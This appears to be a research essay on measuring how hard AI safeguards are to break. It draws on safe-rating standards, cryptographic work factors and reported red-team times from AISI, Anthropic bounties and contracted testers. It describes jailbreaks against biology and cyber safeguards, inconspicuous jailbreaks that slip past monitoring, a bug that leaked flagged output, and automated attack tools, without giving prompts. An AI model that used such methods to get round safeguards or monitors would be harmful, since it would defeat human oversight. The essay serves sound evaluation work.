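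The difference makes sense because forced entry is noisy, and a guard may arrive before it succeeds. Even if the guard comes too late, the owner knows that someone has seen the documents and can change the codes or plans in them. Surreptitious entry alerts neither the guard nor the owner, so the intruder can spread the work over many nights and return to read new documents, while the owner goes on relying on secrets that an enemy already has. The container itself must therefore provide almost all the protection against surreptitious entry. Class 6 cabinets take this reasoning further. Under the federal specification *AA-F-358J*, they are labeled as having the same resistance to covert and surreptitious entry but "No forced entry requirement".

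The timing rules resemble those for commercial safes. Under *AA-C-2859A*, a federal description for weapons containers, testers get enough time to study the design before they start and may try any number of methods. No more than two people may work at once, and time spent on rest and safety precautions doesn't count. Their tools must fit into two bags of at most 0.42 cubic metres each and weigh no more than 68 kg. These limits describe a particular attacker, roughly two people with a vehicle nearby, in terms that anyone can check.

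A jailbreak that monitoring flags within minutes is comparable to forced entry, while one that passes for a student's chemistry questions is closer to surreptitious entry. An average time to breach combines the two. If a red team finds a conspicuous jailbreak after five hours and an inconspicuous one after 40, the second result may matter far more, because the developer would not know to repair the flaw or ban the user. Testers could run the developer's monitoring during the attack and report separate times for the jailbreaks it detected and those it missed.

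### What makes the ratings work

*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) surveys safes and vaults with an emphasis on the metrics used to evaluate them. The safe trade specifies the attacker with a precision that stands out to someone used to software, mostly through a closed list of tools. Nobody can test every possible attack, but a burglar has a limited number of ways to get through steel and concrete. EN 1143-1 groups the tools for cutting, drilling, levering, hammering and melting into tables, with limits on weight and power. It also covers inventions as "specially made tools", which carry a basic value of 18 or 28 units and must stay within size and power limits too.

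A buyer can also see from a closed list what the rating leaves out. UL's standard for vault doors, UL 608, has four classes, from 15 minutes to two hours. According to the vendor Lasting Safe's copy of its scope, the standard expressly excludes explosives and the thermal lance, a burning bar that cuts through metal. A bank worried about either knows it needs additional protection.

The list of tools stays useful because tools and materials change slowly. Editions of EN 1143-1 appeared in 2005, 2012 and 2019, and a revision every seven years was apparently frequent enough. A safe made in 2012 was just as strong in 2019, though some burglars may have had better tools by then. The 2019 edition added an optional test called T2 with a further list of tools, and safes that pass it carry "T2" after their grade.

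The testers know the design, so the rating still holds if a burglar steals the drawings. Strictly, the results apply only to the safe that the team attacked, but the manufacturer can make more safes from the same drawings, and their steel will behave in much the same way ten years later.

A safe's minutes of resistance are worth paying for because they give someone time to respond. Under EN 1143-1, safes of grade III and above must have a cable hole or another provision for connecting an alarm. Thirty minutes of resistance is valuable if guards arrive in ten, but it does little to stop a burglar who has an empty building for the weekend. The rating measures only how long the safe resists attack, so the owner has to arrange the response.

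### The Securam locks

At the Def Con hacking conference in 2025, Mark Omo and James Rowley presented two ways to open safes with Securam ProLogic electronic locks. InfoconDB's listing for the talk, *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, advertised a live demonstration of cracking "UL-certified High-Security Electronic Locks". One technique exploits a feature meant to let locksmiths open the lock. Schneier's *Hacking Electronic Safes* quotes Omo as saying that this technique requires no specialised hardware and seems to work on almost any ProLogic lock. Omo is extrapolating from the locks the two men tested, but the claim is plausible because locks in one product line tend to share software.

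The researchers had told Securam about both techniques in the spring of 2024. They kept the techniques secret for more than a year because the company threatened legal action, and went ahead with the talk only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed to represent them for free. Securam said it would update its locks by the end of 2025 but had no plans to patch locks already sold, according to Schneier (2025). The researchers discussed the lawyers' intervention in an Embedded.fm interview, *The Password Is All Zeros*. It is unclear from published accounts, which focus on Securam, whether UL reviewed the locks' certification or changed its test.

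This does not contradict the minutes on a UL label, because the steel takes as long to cut as it did before, but the burglar does not need to cut it. UL had certified the locks too, so either its lock test did not include this route or the testers missed it. European standards explicitly separate testing the safe from testing its lock. EN 1143-1 forbids testers to pick or manipulate the lock without damaging it, and requires the safe to have a lock that meets a separate standard, EN 1300. This division is sensible, since people who are good at cutting steel may know little about locks, but it produces two ratings for one safe, and a burglar will choose whichever route is easier. If someone could open the lock in two minutes with the lightest class of tool and no basic value, the EN 1143-1 formula would give 2 × 5 = 10 units, which is below the 30 required for grade 0, the lowest grade.

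The idea of attacking a safe's electronics had been public for a decade before Omo and Rowley's talk. InfoconDB lists a 2015 Def Con talk on hacking "smart" safes, and Schneier (2016) described how a hacker called Plore recovered the codes of electronic locks that UL had designated Type 1 High Security. Testers can easily add a new saw to a test, since they can buy one and time it, but covering any mistake in the lock's software is much harder because they would have to find the mistake first.

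Electronic locks also make it possible for one flaw to compromise many safes. Someone who cuts open one safe has to do the same work on the next. Finding a software flaw takes skill, but other people can then use it on every lock that shares it, with little skill or time. An attack time measured on one safe is therefore a poor guide to this kind of risk.

### Which conditions an AI safeguard meets

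An AI safeguard is more like the Securam lock than the steel around it, because a universal jailbreak, like a software flaw, is easy to copy. Some of the conditions used in rating safes can still apply to AI safeguards.

The easiest condition for developers to meet is that testers know the design. Developers can tell a red team how the classifiers work, let it study them before timing starts, and give it more access than an ordinary user has. The result is more conservative and remains valid if details of the safeguards leak. If the developer withholds this information, some of the measured difficulty may come from secrecy alone.

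Testers can attack a fixed sample, meaning one version of a model with one set of classifiers, but the developer may retrain either the following week. A rating would have to specify the version tested and lapse when the model or classifiers change, because an update that closes one jailbreak may open another. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it can repair the safeguard for every user at once, whereas the locks Securam had already sold stayed as they were.

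Monitoring and account bans serve as the alarm for AI safeguards, but they protect less than a safe's alarm does. If a guard arrives 20 minutes into a burglary that takes 30, the safe is still closed. A user caught after 20 minutes of successful jailbreaking keeps the answers already received. Monitoring and bans can prevent only further help, so their value depends on how much more help the user's project needs.

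Testers cannot write a complete list of tools for attacking AI safeguards, because the tools are words, and limits on weight or wattage do not narrow the choice. They can still test against a fixed list, as FAR.AI in effect did with its prepared jailbreaks. Like a UL class, the results are useful for comparing products under the same attack. They are much weaker evidence about new attacks, and they do not cover flaws in the surrounding product, such as an account-recovery process that lets banned users back in.

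AI attacks also change quickly. Attackers will presumably eventually get automated tools comparable to Anthropic's internal method for finding jailbreaks, and an attack time that a red team measured before then could become obsolete within months, even if the developer changed nothing. A seven-year revision cycle would be far too slow. Besides a version number, an AI rating needs either an expiry date or a commitment to repeat the test whenever attack tools improve noticeably.

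Red teams would also have to count the time they spend reading, thinking and trying things that fail. Safe testers study the drawings and plan their attack before timing begins, which is reasonable because a burglar still has to do the cutting afterwards. With a jailbreak, almost all the work is planning and experiment, and sending the finished prompt takes seconds. If testers counted only those seconds, strong and weak safeguards would get nearly the same score. Including the earlier work makes the result depend much more on who the testers are, what they already know and how honestly they record their hours.

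## Measuring the time red teams need to break AI safeguards

Red teams have broken some AI safeguards in ten minutes and failed to break others in thousands of hours. Part of that difference is due to how strong the safeguards were. Much of the rest probably comes from who attacked, what they already knew, and whether the hours were worked by one expert or added up across many people.

### Times from expert teams

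The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading models by arrangement with their developers. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two tests on models released six months apart. In each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to biological misuse requests. Finding one took 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second.

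The time rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but the two figures measure different kinds of work. The red teamer broke the first model's safeguards by finding and applying an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it. The second model required the red teamer to develop a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop something similar.

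The time to breach also depends on the model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said that breaking different companies' latest models took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. AISI does not name the two models it tested six months apart, so some of the fortyfold rise may be a difference between companies. The type of request matters even more. On a single model, the team needed about 5 hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones, because companies have concentrated their defences on a narrow set of topics. A time to breach therefore applies only to one domain of one model. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said that the team was working on better ones.

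Developers need to test each release, because they cannot assume that the time red teams need to break its safeguards will rise as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

In spring 2026 AISI attacked the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had selected, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six hours apply only to the version the team attacked.

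The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives "about six hours" for what appears to be the same test. Its reporter also watched four of the institute's experts attack another model using a custom program that sent thousands of automated prompts. If four people each spent six hours on GPT-5.5, they did 24 hours of work in total. Neither account specifies whether its figure is elapsed time or the total time worked by everyone involved. US government ratings for security containers avoid this ambiguity by counting in man-minutes.

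### Times from bounties and contracted testers

Anthropic's tests involved far more people. For the bounty on its prototype Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants and counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and been blocked at least three times. Participants knew the target questions and how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours.

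The researchers made this estimate by dividing the usage logs into short time slots and counting every slot in which a participant used the system. Logs miss the time people spend thinking, so the researchers also surveyed participants and used the replies to calibrate the total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the researchers warn that self-reported hours may have inflated the estimate. The prototype was too strict for real use, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A developer can always lengthen the time to breach by refusing more requests, so that time is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

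One participant at first appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but a bug had let participants receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues attributed the success to the bug and did not count it. That is fair in a test of the classifiers, but a real attacker would have kept the answers, so a test of the whole product should have counted the jailbreak and recorded the time taken to reach it. In a later public test of Constitutional Classifiers, participants spent more than 3,700 hours and produced one fully successful universal jailbreak.

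Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties as Anthropic improved the design. In the older design, one classifier read prompts and another read answers. Participants found four universal jailbreaks against it and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Against a classifier that read the prompt and answer together, participants found one, after 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version built for everyday use without finding a universal jailbreak, although one participant found a high-risk jailbreak (more than five of eight questions answered) after 30 hours. This version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its result is more relevant to a product than the prototype's.

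The newer tests mostly concern cyberattacks. SC Media reported that a bounty for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, but no universal one. In September, Anthropic published test results alongside Claude Fable 5.1 in the model's *System Card* (2026). Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent roughly 74 hours trying to make the model reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws and found no universal jailbreak.

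Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaches, but Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that the model had given only help that its policy allows. In four of the sessions, the testers still got a working attack after a second, weaker AI model supplied the critical parts. Whether those four sessions count as breaks depends on whether the assessor is measuring the time to a policy violation or the time to a working attack.

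| Reported by | Target | Attackers | Working time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unnamed model, biology | Expert red teamer | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, from a public attack |
| AISI | Unnamed model six months newer, biology | Expert red teamer | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, newly developed |
| The Decoder | GPT-5.5, cyberattack | AISI's red team | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
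| Sharma and colleagues | Prototype classifiers, weapons | 183 active participants | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Everyday-use classifiers, weapons | Bounty participants | About 1,736 hours | One high-risk jailbreak, none universal |
| SC Media | Fable 5, cyberattack | Bounty participants | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1, cyberattack | One contracted team | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

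### Why a crowd's hours differ from an expert's

The hours in this table don't show that Anthropic's prototype was hundreds of times harder to break than the models AISI attacked. The 4,720 hours were spread over 183 active participants, or about 26 hours each, and many people working briefly don't learn as much as one person working for the same total time. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of accumulated learning, as the one against the combined classifier did, most participants stopped long before they could have found one.

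A crowd also mixes people of very different ability. Suppose a test collects 1,000 hours, 900 from people who would never find a jailbreak and 100 from experts who find one every 50 hours on average. The test should produce about two jailbreaks, or one per 500 pooled hours, which is ten times as long as an expert needs. About one time in seven, it would produce none by chance (e⁻² = 13.5%).

Crowds have an advantage too, because people try different things and one of them may think of an attack that a small team would miss. But bounty participants compete for the reward and have little reason to share half-finished ideas, so they probably spend many of their hours repeating one another's first attempts. An expert team makes those attempts once, and may have made them years ago on other models. AISI's seven hours depended on that kind of experience but don't include the time spent gaining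 it.

Bounties also produce two times that are easy to confuse. For the classifiers built for everyday use, Cunningham and colleagues give both 30 hours and 1,736 hours. The 30 hours are what the one successful participant needed to find a high-risk jailbreak, and the 1,736 include the work of everyone who failed. An average over successful participants alone makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. Imagine ten red teamers who each stop after 40 hours if they have found nothing. Two succeed, after 20 and 30 hours. The successful pair averages 25 hours, but the group worked for

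20 + 30 + (8 × 40) = 370 hours

and found two jailbreaks, one per 185 hours. The average of 25 could never have exceeded 40, however strong the safeguard, because nobody worked longer than that.

Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using breaches per thousand requests as their main measure. Participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 requests against the older classifiers and one in 198,000 against the newer, everyday-use version, a rate almost four times lower. The newer system is probably stronger, but these counts alone don't establish that, because with so few breaches, chance could account for much of the gap. If both systems were equally hard to break and breaches fell at random among the requests, the newer one would do at least this well about 15% of the time. The researchers also replaced half of the questions and raised the rewards between the two tests.

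### What a test without a breach can prove

Statisticians can turn a censored result into a numerical bound if they assume that every hour of attack has the same small chance of success. Let λ be the rate of breaches per hour and H the number of hours. The chance of seeing no breach is then

e^(−λH).

The larger λ is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% bound is the value of λ at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

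e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / H ≈ 3 / H.

After 1,000 hours without a breach, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. The average time to breach is then at least 1,000 / 3, or about 333 hours. The result does not show that a breach takes 1,000 hours, and it leaves room for a good deal of risk. At a rate of 0.003 per hour, an attacker who works for 40 hours succeeds with a probability of

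1 − e^(−0.003 × 40) = 11%.

By the same rule, the 74 hours without a universal jailbreak in the Fable 5.1 test would be consistent with an average time to breach of only 25 hours. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 hours has less than a 1% chance of success, a developer would need about 30,000 hours of testing without a breach, or about 15 years of one person's full-time work. No published test is nearly that long. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic judges that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It bases this judgment on several kinds of test, and 1,000 hours of bounty work alone would not be enough to support it.

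When a test does produce breaches, the 3 is replaced by a larger number, about 4.7 for one breach and 6.3 for two. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours therefore implies an average of at least 3,700 / 4.7, or nearly 790, hours per jailbreak. If the breach rate is constant and the attackers are similar, this is better evidence of difficulty than 1,000 hours with no breach, even though the first test would be reported as a failure.

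### Why the rate is unlikely to be constant

Attackers learn. Someone in the thirtieth hour knows which approaches the classifiers catch and is more likely to succeed in the next hour than a beginner. Suppose that the rate rises in proportion to the time t that an attacker has already spent, so that it equals a × t. The chance that one attacker finds nothing in t hours is then

e^(−at²/2).

It now matters how a test divides its hours. If 40 people work for 25 hours each and find nothing, the 95% bound on a is

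3 / (40 × 25² / 2) = 0.00024.

At that value, half of attackers who kept going would succeed within 76 hours. If one person works for all 1,000 hours and finds nothing, the bound on a is 0.000006, and half would succeed within about 480 hours. If the rate were constant, the figure would be 231 hours in both cases. The same 1,000 hours can therefore support claims that differ sixfold, and the arrangement that resembles a bounty supports the weaker claim. Nobody has shown that the rate rises in exactly this way, but readers can't check if a developer reports only the total.

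The rate can also fall. Attackers try their easy ideas first, and once those have failed they may have nothing left to try. When attackers vary in skill, those still working after many failures are probably the weaker ones, so late hours add less evidence than early ones. Also, if people who are making no progress give up early, the remaining hours come mostly from people with a promising lead, and the pooled rate no longer describes either group.

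Sharing upsets the calculation most, because it makes attackers' results depend on one another. Forty people who work separately give forty more or less independent chances of a breach. If one of them posts a partial success on a forum, the breach rate jumps for everyone at once. If someone posts a complete jailbreak, everyone else can breach the safeguards in the few minutes it takes to copy it. AISI's 10-minute result is an example. The developer's repairs lengthen the time to breach, but they also change the system being tested, so an assessor cannot simply add the hours a team spent before a repair to the hours spent afterwards.

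### Human hours and automated attacks

Many of the hours counted as human work include substantial automation. Participants in the bounty on the everyday-use classifiers sent about 114 requests per hour, those in the Fable 5 bounty about 100, and the Trajectory Labs team about 88. Few people can write a new prompt and read the answer every 30 to 40 seconds for hours, so scripts or other AI models probably did part of the work. A red teamer who typed every prompt and one who supervised a program that sent thousands could both record ten hours.

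Bounty participants sent 569,000 requests to one intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Automated attacks have since succeeded against classifiers that had long resisted human attackers, and in February 2026 AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

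A rating in human hours therefore holds only for attackers who lack such tools. Building a tool may take experts months, but each use afterwards takes a few hours of supervision or less. The rating is still useful for describing what an unaided person can do, if it is labelled that way, but it doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to break for an attacker who can download the tool.

Developers have begun to measure automated red teaming in computing time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. These can't be converted into human hours at a fixed rate, because the rate depends on how good the search program is. The figure also measures OpenAI's total search effort, and it could be turned into a time to breach only if OpenAI reported how much searching each discovery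 took.

Anthropic instead limits how many times an automated attacker can call the target model. The attacker is an AI model without safeguards that plays a human red teamer. It may make up to 400 calls, going back to an earlier point whenever the target blocks it. SC Media reports a success rate of 5.4% against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. This test is much easier to repeat than a bounty. For the September system card, Anthropic revised the tasks, ran the attacker eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. But the limit is low, and Anthropic described most of the original tasks as simple. A model that withstands 400 calls may fail after 40,000, so publishing the success rate at several limits would help.

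Success rates on a fixed set of attacks show even less about how long a safeguard takes to break. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against those attacks, but the refusal rates do not show how long someone would need to devise one that works.

### The minimum a reported time should state

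Anyone who publishes a time to breach, or a test that ended without one, should state at least:

- how many people attacked, how skilled they were, and how well they already knew this system or its predecessors
- which version of the model and safeguards they attacked, in which domain, what share of ordinary traffic the safeguards refuse, and whether the developer repaired anything during the test
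- what access and feedback the attackers had, and whether monitoring and account bans were active
- what counted as a breach, and whether a breach or the end of the budget stopped the clock
- the hours for each attacker, including those who failed, and whether the figures come from logs or from memory
- what automated tools the attackers used, with the number of requests and the computing time.

The hours each attacker spent matter most, because assessors need them, not just the total, to try out different assumptions about learning. Publishing them would also take little extra work, since bounty organisers already compute each participant's hours to get the total. Even one of the better reports, Anthropic's on the Trajectory Labs test, gives the total hours, requests, tasks and outcome but not the number of testers, so the 74 hours could be two weeks' work for one person or a single long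 day for nine.

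## How cryptography states an attacker's work

The number of hours an attack takes means little without knowing who the attacker was. Cryptographers avoid much of this problem by counting operations, such as trying one key, which take about the same amount of computing whoever performs them. A scheme has a strength of n bits if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations. Each added bit doubles the work, so ten added bits multiply it by about a thousand. Anyone who knows how fast an attacker's computers are can convert the strength into the time an attack would take.

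### What 56 and 128 bits mean in practice

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and its partners built a machine that tried roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes

2⁵⁶ / (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

On average, a search finds the key about halfway through. EFF reported that its machine won a public contest in 56 hours, so it had tried only about a quarter of the keys. The machine cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-time research and design, according to the chip company Rambus, so a second machine would presumably have cost much less. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 ordinary computers, reached 245 billion keys a second. EFF (1999) announced that together they found the next contest's key in 22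 hours and 15 minutes.

Now suppose that an attacker can try 10¹⁸ keys a second, about 11 million times as many as the 1998 machine. For a cipher with 128-bit keys, the full search takes

2¹²⁸ / 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 10¹³ years.

That is nearly 800 times the age of the universe, so the conclusion holds even if the estimate of the attacker's speed is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Estimates of jailbreak difficulty have no such margin. With the same error, a jailbreak estimated to take a year of work could take a morning.

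### Why the number of keys is not enough

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed such a measure in 1949, the average work (in man-hours, for example) needed to find the key from a given amount of encrypted text. He also showed why a large number of keys can be misleading. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is equivalent to an 88-bit key and over five billion times as many as DES has. Yet people solve such ciphers with a pencil, because some letters are more common than others and a solver can check guesses about single letters. If each check ruled out half of the remaining keys, about 88 checks would be enough.

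Strength therefore depends on the attack that takes the least work, and a designer has to worry about attacks that nobody has thought of. Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* notes that nobody can prove any known practical system secure in this sense. In practice, people call a system secure if the best known attack would take an unreasonable amount of computer time. A figure such as "128 bits" thus reflects the attacks known today, and a new attack can suddenly lower it.

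### The objection from undiscovered errors

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the work factor as a principle for designing secure computers. The principle, which they took from physical security, is to compare the effort needed to get past a protection with the resources of a potential attacker. Their example was a password of four letters, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Such a password might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tried a million guesses a second could try them all in less than half a second.

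They warned, however, that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A designer can calculate a work factor directly only if there is a systematic attack, meaning a procedure that is sure to succeed after a number of steps that the designer can count.
2. Many computer protections have no such attack. A correctly programmed check on who may open a file refuses an intruder on the billionth attempt just as it did on the first.
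3. Attackers get past these protections indirectly, by waiting for a hardware fault or by finding a mistake in how someone built them.
4. It is very hard to estimate reliably how long such a wait or search will take.
5. Many computer protections therefore have no work factor that a designer can calculate.

This is the main objection to stating any work factor for AI safeguards, because a jailbreak exploits a mistake by a model or classifier. Premise 2 is not strictly true of AI safeguards, since an attacker could in theory send every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens each. Red teams have found universal jailbreaks within hours, so the number of possible prompts is useless as an estimate of difficulty, much as 26! is for the letter-replacement cipher.

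Premise 4 is weaker for AI safeguards than for the programs Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. A short program may contain one serious mistake or none, and finding a single hidden mistake could take almost any amount of time. Classifiers learn from examples and misjudge many inputs, and red teams have repeatedly found different jailbreaks in the same system. When there are many mistakes, the time to find the first is more predictable, and testers can estimate it from the number of breaches and the hours spent attacking. So the objection rules out calculating a work factor from an AI safeguard's design, but assessors can still estimate one by experiment for a stated kind of attacker.

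Cryptographic products have the same weakness, because a strength in bits describes only the best attack on the mathematics, and most practical problems arise elsewhere in the product. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and reported that eight failed. In each case, the flaw was one level above the hard mathematical problem on which the construction relied. One electronic voting protocol, for example, was meant to stop voters from proving to a vote buyer how they had voted. Attackers could defeat that protection without solving the underlying problem, which was as hard as before.

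### End dates and falling prices

Strength estimates can go out of date, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives them end dates. The blog post *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012) reproduces an earlier version of NIST's schedule and lists the key length that RSA, a widely used public-key method, needs for each strength.

| Strength | RSA key length | Use for protecting new data |
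|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024 bits | Disallowed from 2014 |
| 112 bits | 2,048 bits | Disallowed from 2031 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 bits | Acceptable in 2031 and beyond |

RSA keys are much longer than their strength in bits because an attacker can factor a large number instead of trying every key. Raising the strength from 112 to 128 bits takes 1,024 more bits of key, or 64 for each added bit of strength.

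NIST's main guidance on managing keys is still Barker (2020), *Recommendation for Key Management*, but a draft revision (NIST, 2025) removes these dates and refers readers to a separate document on approved algorithms. The final edition of that document dates from 2019. A draft replacement from 2024 would raise the minimum strength from 112 to 128 bits, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, which still listed it as a draft in mid-2026.

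For RSA and elliptic-curve methods, 128 bits will not be enough either, because a large enough quantum computer could break them far faster than an ordinary computer can. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing them. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives 2035 as the last year in which NIST's standards will allow them. Federal agencies have earlier milestones, 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for digital signatures. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate these methods at every approved key size after 2030, advising against them before it bans them. The earlier draft, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduced in a paper, would have deprecated only the 112-bit versions then. NIST thus tightened the schedule before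 anyone had a quantum computer that could carry out the attack, because replacing cryptography takes years.

The history of SHA-1 shows how far the estimated cost of an attack can fall. SHA-1 is a hash function, which reduces any file to a short fingerprint, 160 bits long for SHA-1. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which lets a forger substitute one for the other. Simple guessing would find a collision after about 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2012 Bruce Schneier published Jesse Walker's estimate that finding one with a much faster method would cost $2.77 million. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the price at about $11,000, roughly 250 times less. Their attack took about 2⁶¹ operations, so better mathematics had removed about 19 bits of strength. Cheaper computing had also reduced the price of each operation. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms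 and Key Lengths* (NIST, 2024) proposed a schedule for retiring SHA-1.

Faster hardware makes attacks easier fairly gradually, so a standards body can plan for it years ahead. Mathematical advances come suddenly, as do new ways of finding jailbreaks. An AI safeguard's rating therefore needs an early review whenever someone finds a much easier attack, even if the rating already has an end date.

### What AI changed in 2026

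In July Anthropic published attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found largely on its own. The more damaging one was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering for protection against quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. It cut the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same speed, 2⁶⁴ operations would take about 28,000 years.

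Larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to break. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) estimates that the attack lowers the strength of HAWK-512 from a target of 128 bits to at most 108, and speculates that it could be as low as 81. HAWK's designers could restore the old strength by doubling the key size, but Anthropic notes that this would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

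The other main result concerned AES, a cipher that researchers have studied intensively since NIST adopted it in 2001. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its security margin. The model made the best attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, which removes about eight to ten bits of work. The attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. Aumasson thinks it is perhaps more significant that the model found no stronger attack, and none on the full cipher.

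The model did much better against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, than against AES. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds required about 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic reports a preliminary attack that finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. The difference suggests that a strength estimate deserves more trust when more people have tried to lower it.

Other results also mainly concerned schemes that are not in wide use. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) quotes the developers of the CryptanalysisBench benchmark, who say models found a new attack on one encryption scheme and an error in the published security proof of another. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) covers a Chinese company's attacks on experimental schemes. The year's results therefore immediately lowered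 the estimates for several candidates and weakened ciphers, while AES-128 kept its full strength. They also made past scrutiny less reassuring, because HAWK's two years without a serious attack, a censored result, turned out to reveal little about what a new kind of attacker could do in 60 hours.

### The cost of discovery

HAWK-256's 38 bits measure the work of running the attack on one key, not the 60 hours and $100,000 spent finding the attack. Cryptographers can leave out the work of discovery because they assume that the attacker already knows the best published attack and still has to perform 2ⁿ operations on every key.

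With jailbreaks, by contrast, nearly all of the work is in discovery. If assessors rated AI safeguards strictly as cryptographers rate ciphers, by the work needed to carry out the best known attack, any model with a known and unrepaired universal jailbreak would have a strength close to zero. That rating is right for an attacker who has a copy of the jailbreak, but other attackers still need time and money to find one, which a strength in bits excludes. An assessor should therefore report two figures for each safeguard, one for an attacker who has to find a jailbreak and one for an attacker who can copy one.

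### Which practices carry over

Cryptographers specify exactly what the attacker may do. The AES attack requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Because this condition is explicit, researchers can compare the attack with earlier ones and see that it needs far too many messages to be a practical threat. For an AI safeguard, the corresponding conditions are the attacker's access, feedback and tools.

Cryptographers also report the known attack that takes the least work, whereas red-team reports often give an average or the result of a single test. If jailbreaks took 100 hours on average in a developer's bounty, but an outside expert broke the same version in six, the developer should publish the six-hour figure. Developers can report how long the attack took, what it cost and what type of attacker carried it out without publishing the jailbreak.

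Cryptography's public scrutiny is harder for AI developers to copy. Cryptographers publish the full design of a cipher and keep only the key secret, and users can replace the key if it leaks. Competitions such as NIST's let researchers attack candidates before anyone depends on them. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it in July, and no deployed product was at risk. AI safeguards usually have no equivalent of a replaceable key. If a developer published its classifiers in full, attackers could test prompts on their own computers, where the developer couldn't monitor or ban them. Developers can still let many outside testers try a new safeguard before release and publish how much effort each breach took.

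### Whether defenders can add difficulty cheaply

Cryptographers' biggest advantage over attackers is that they can add a lot of strength with little extra computing. AES-256 uses 14 rounds where AES-128 uses ten, so about 40% more computing by the defender multiplies the number of keys by 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers no longer gain so much strength from extra computing, but they can still calculate how much a larger key would add.

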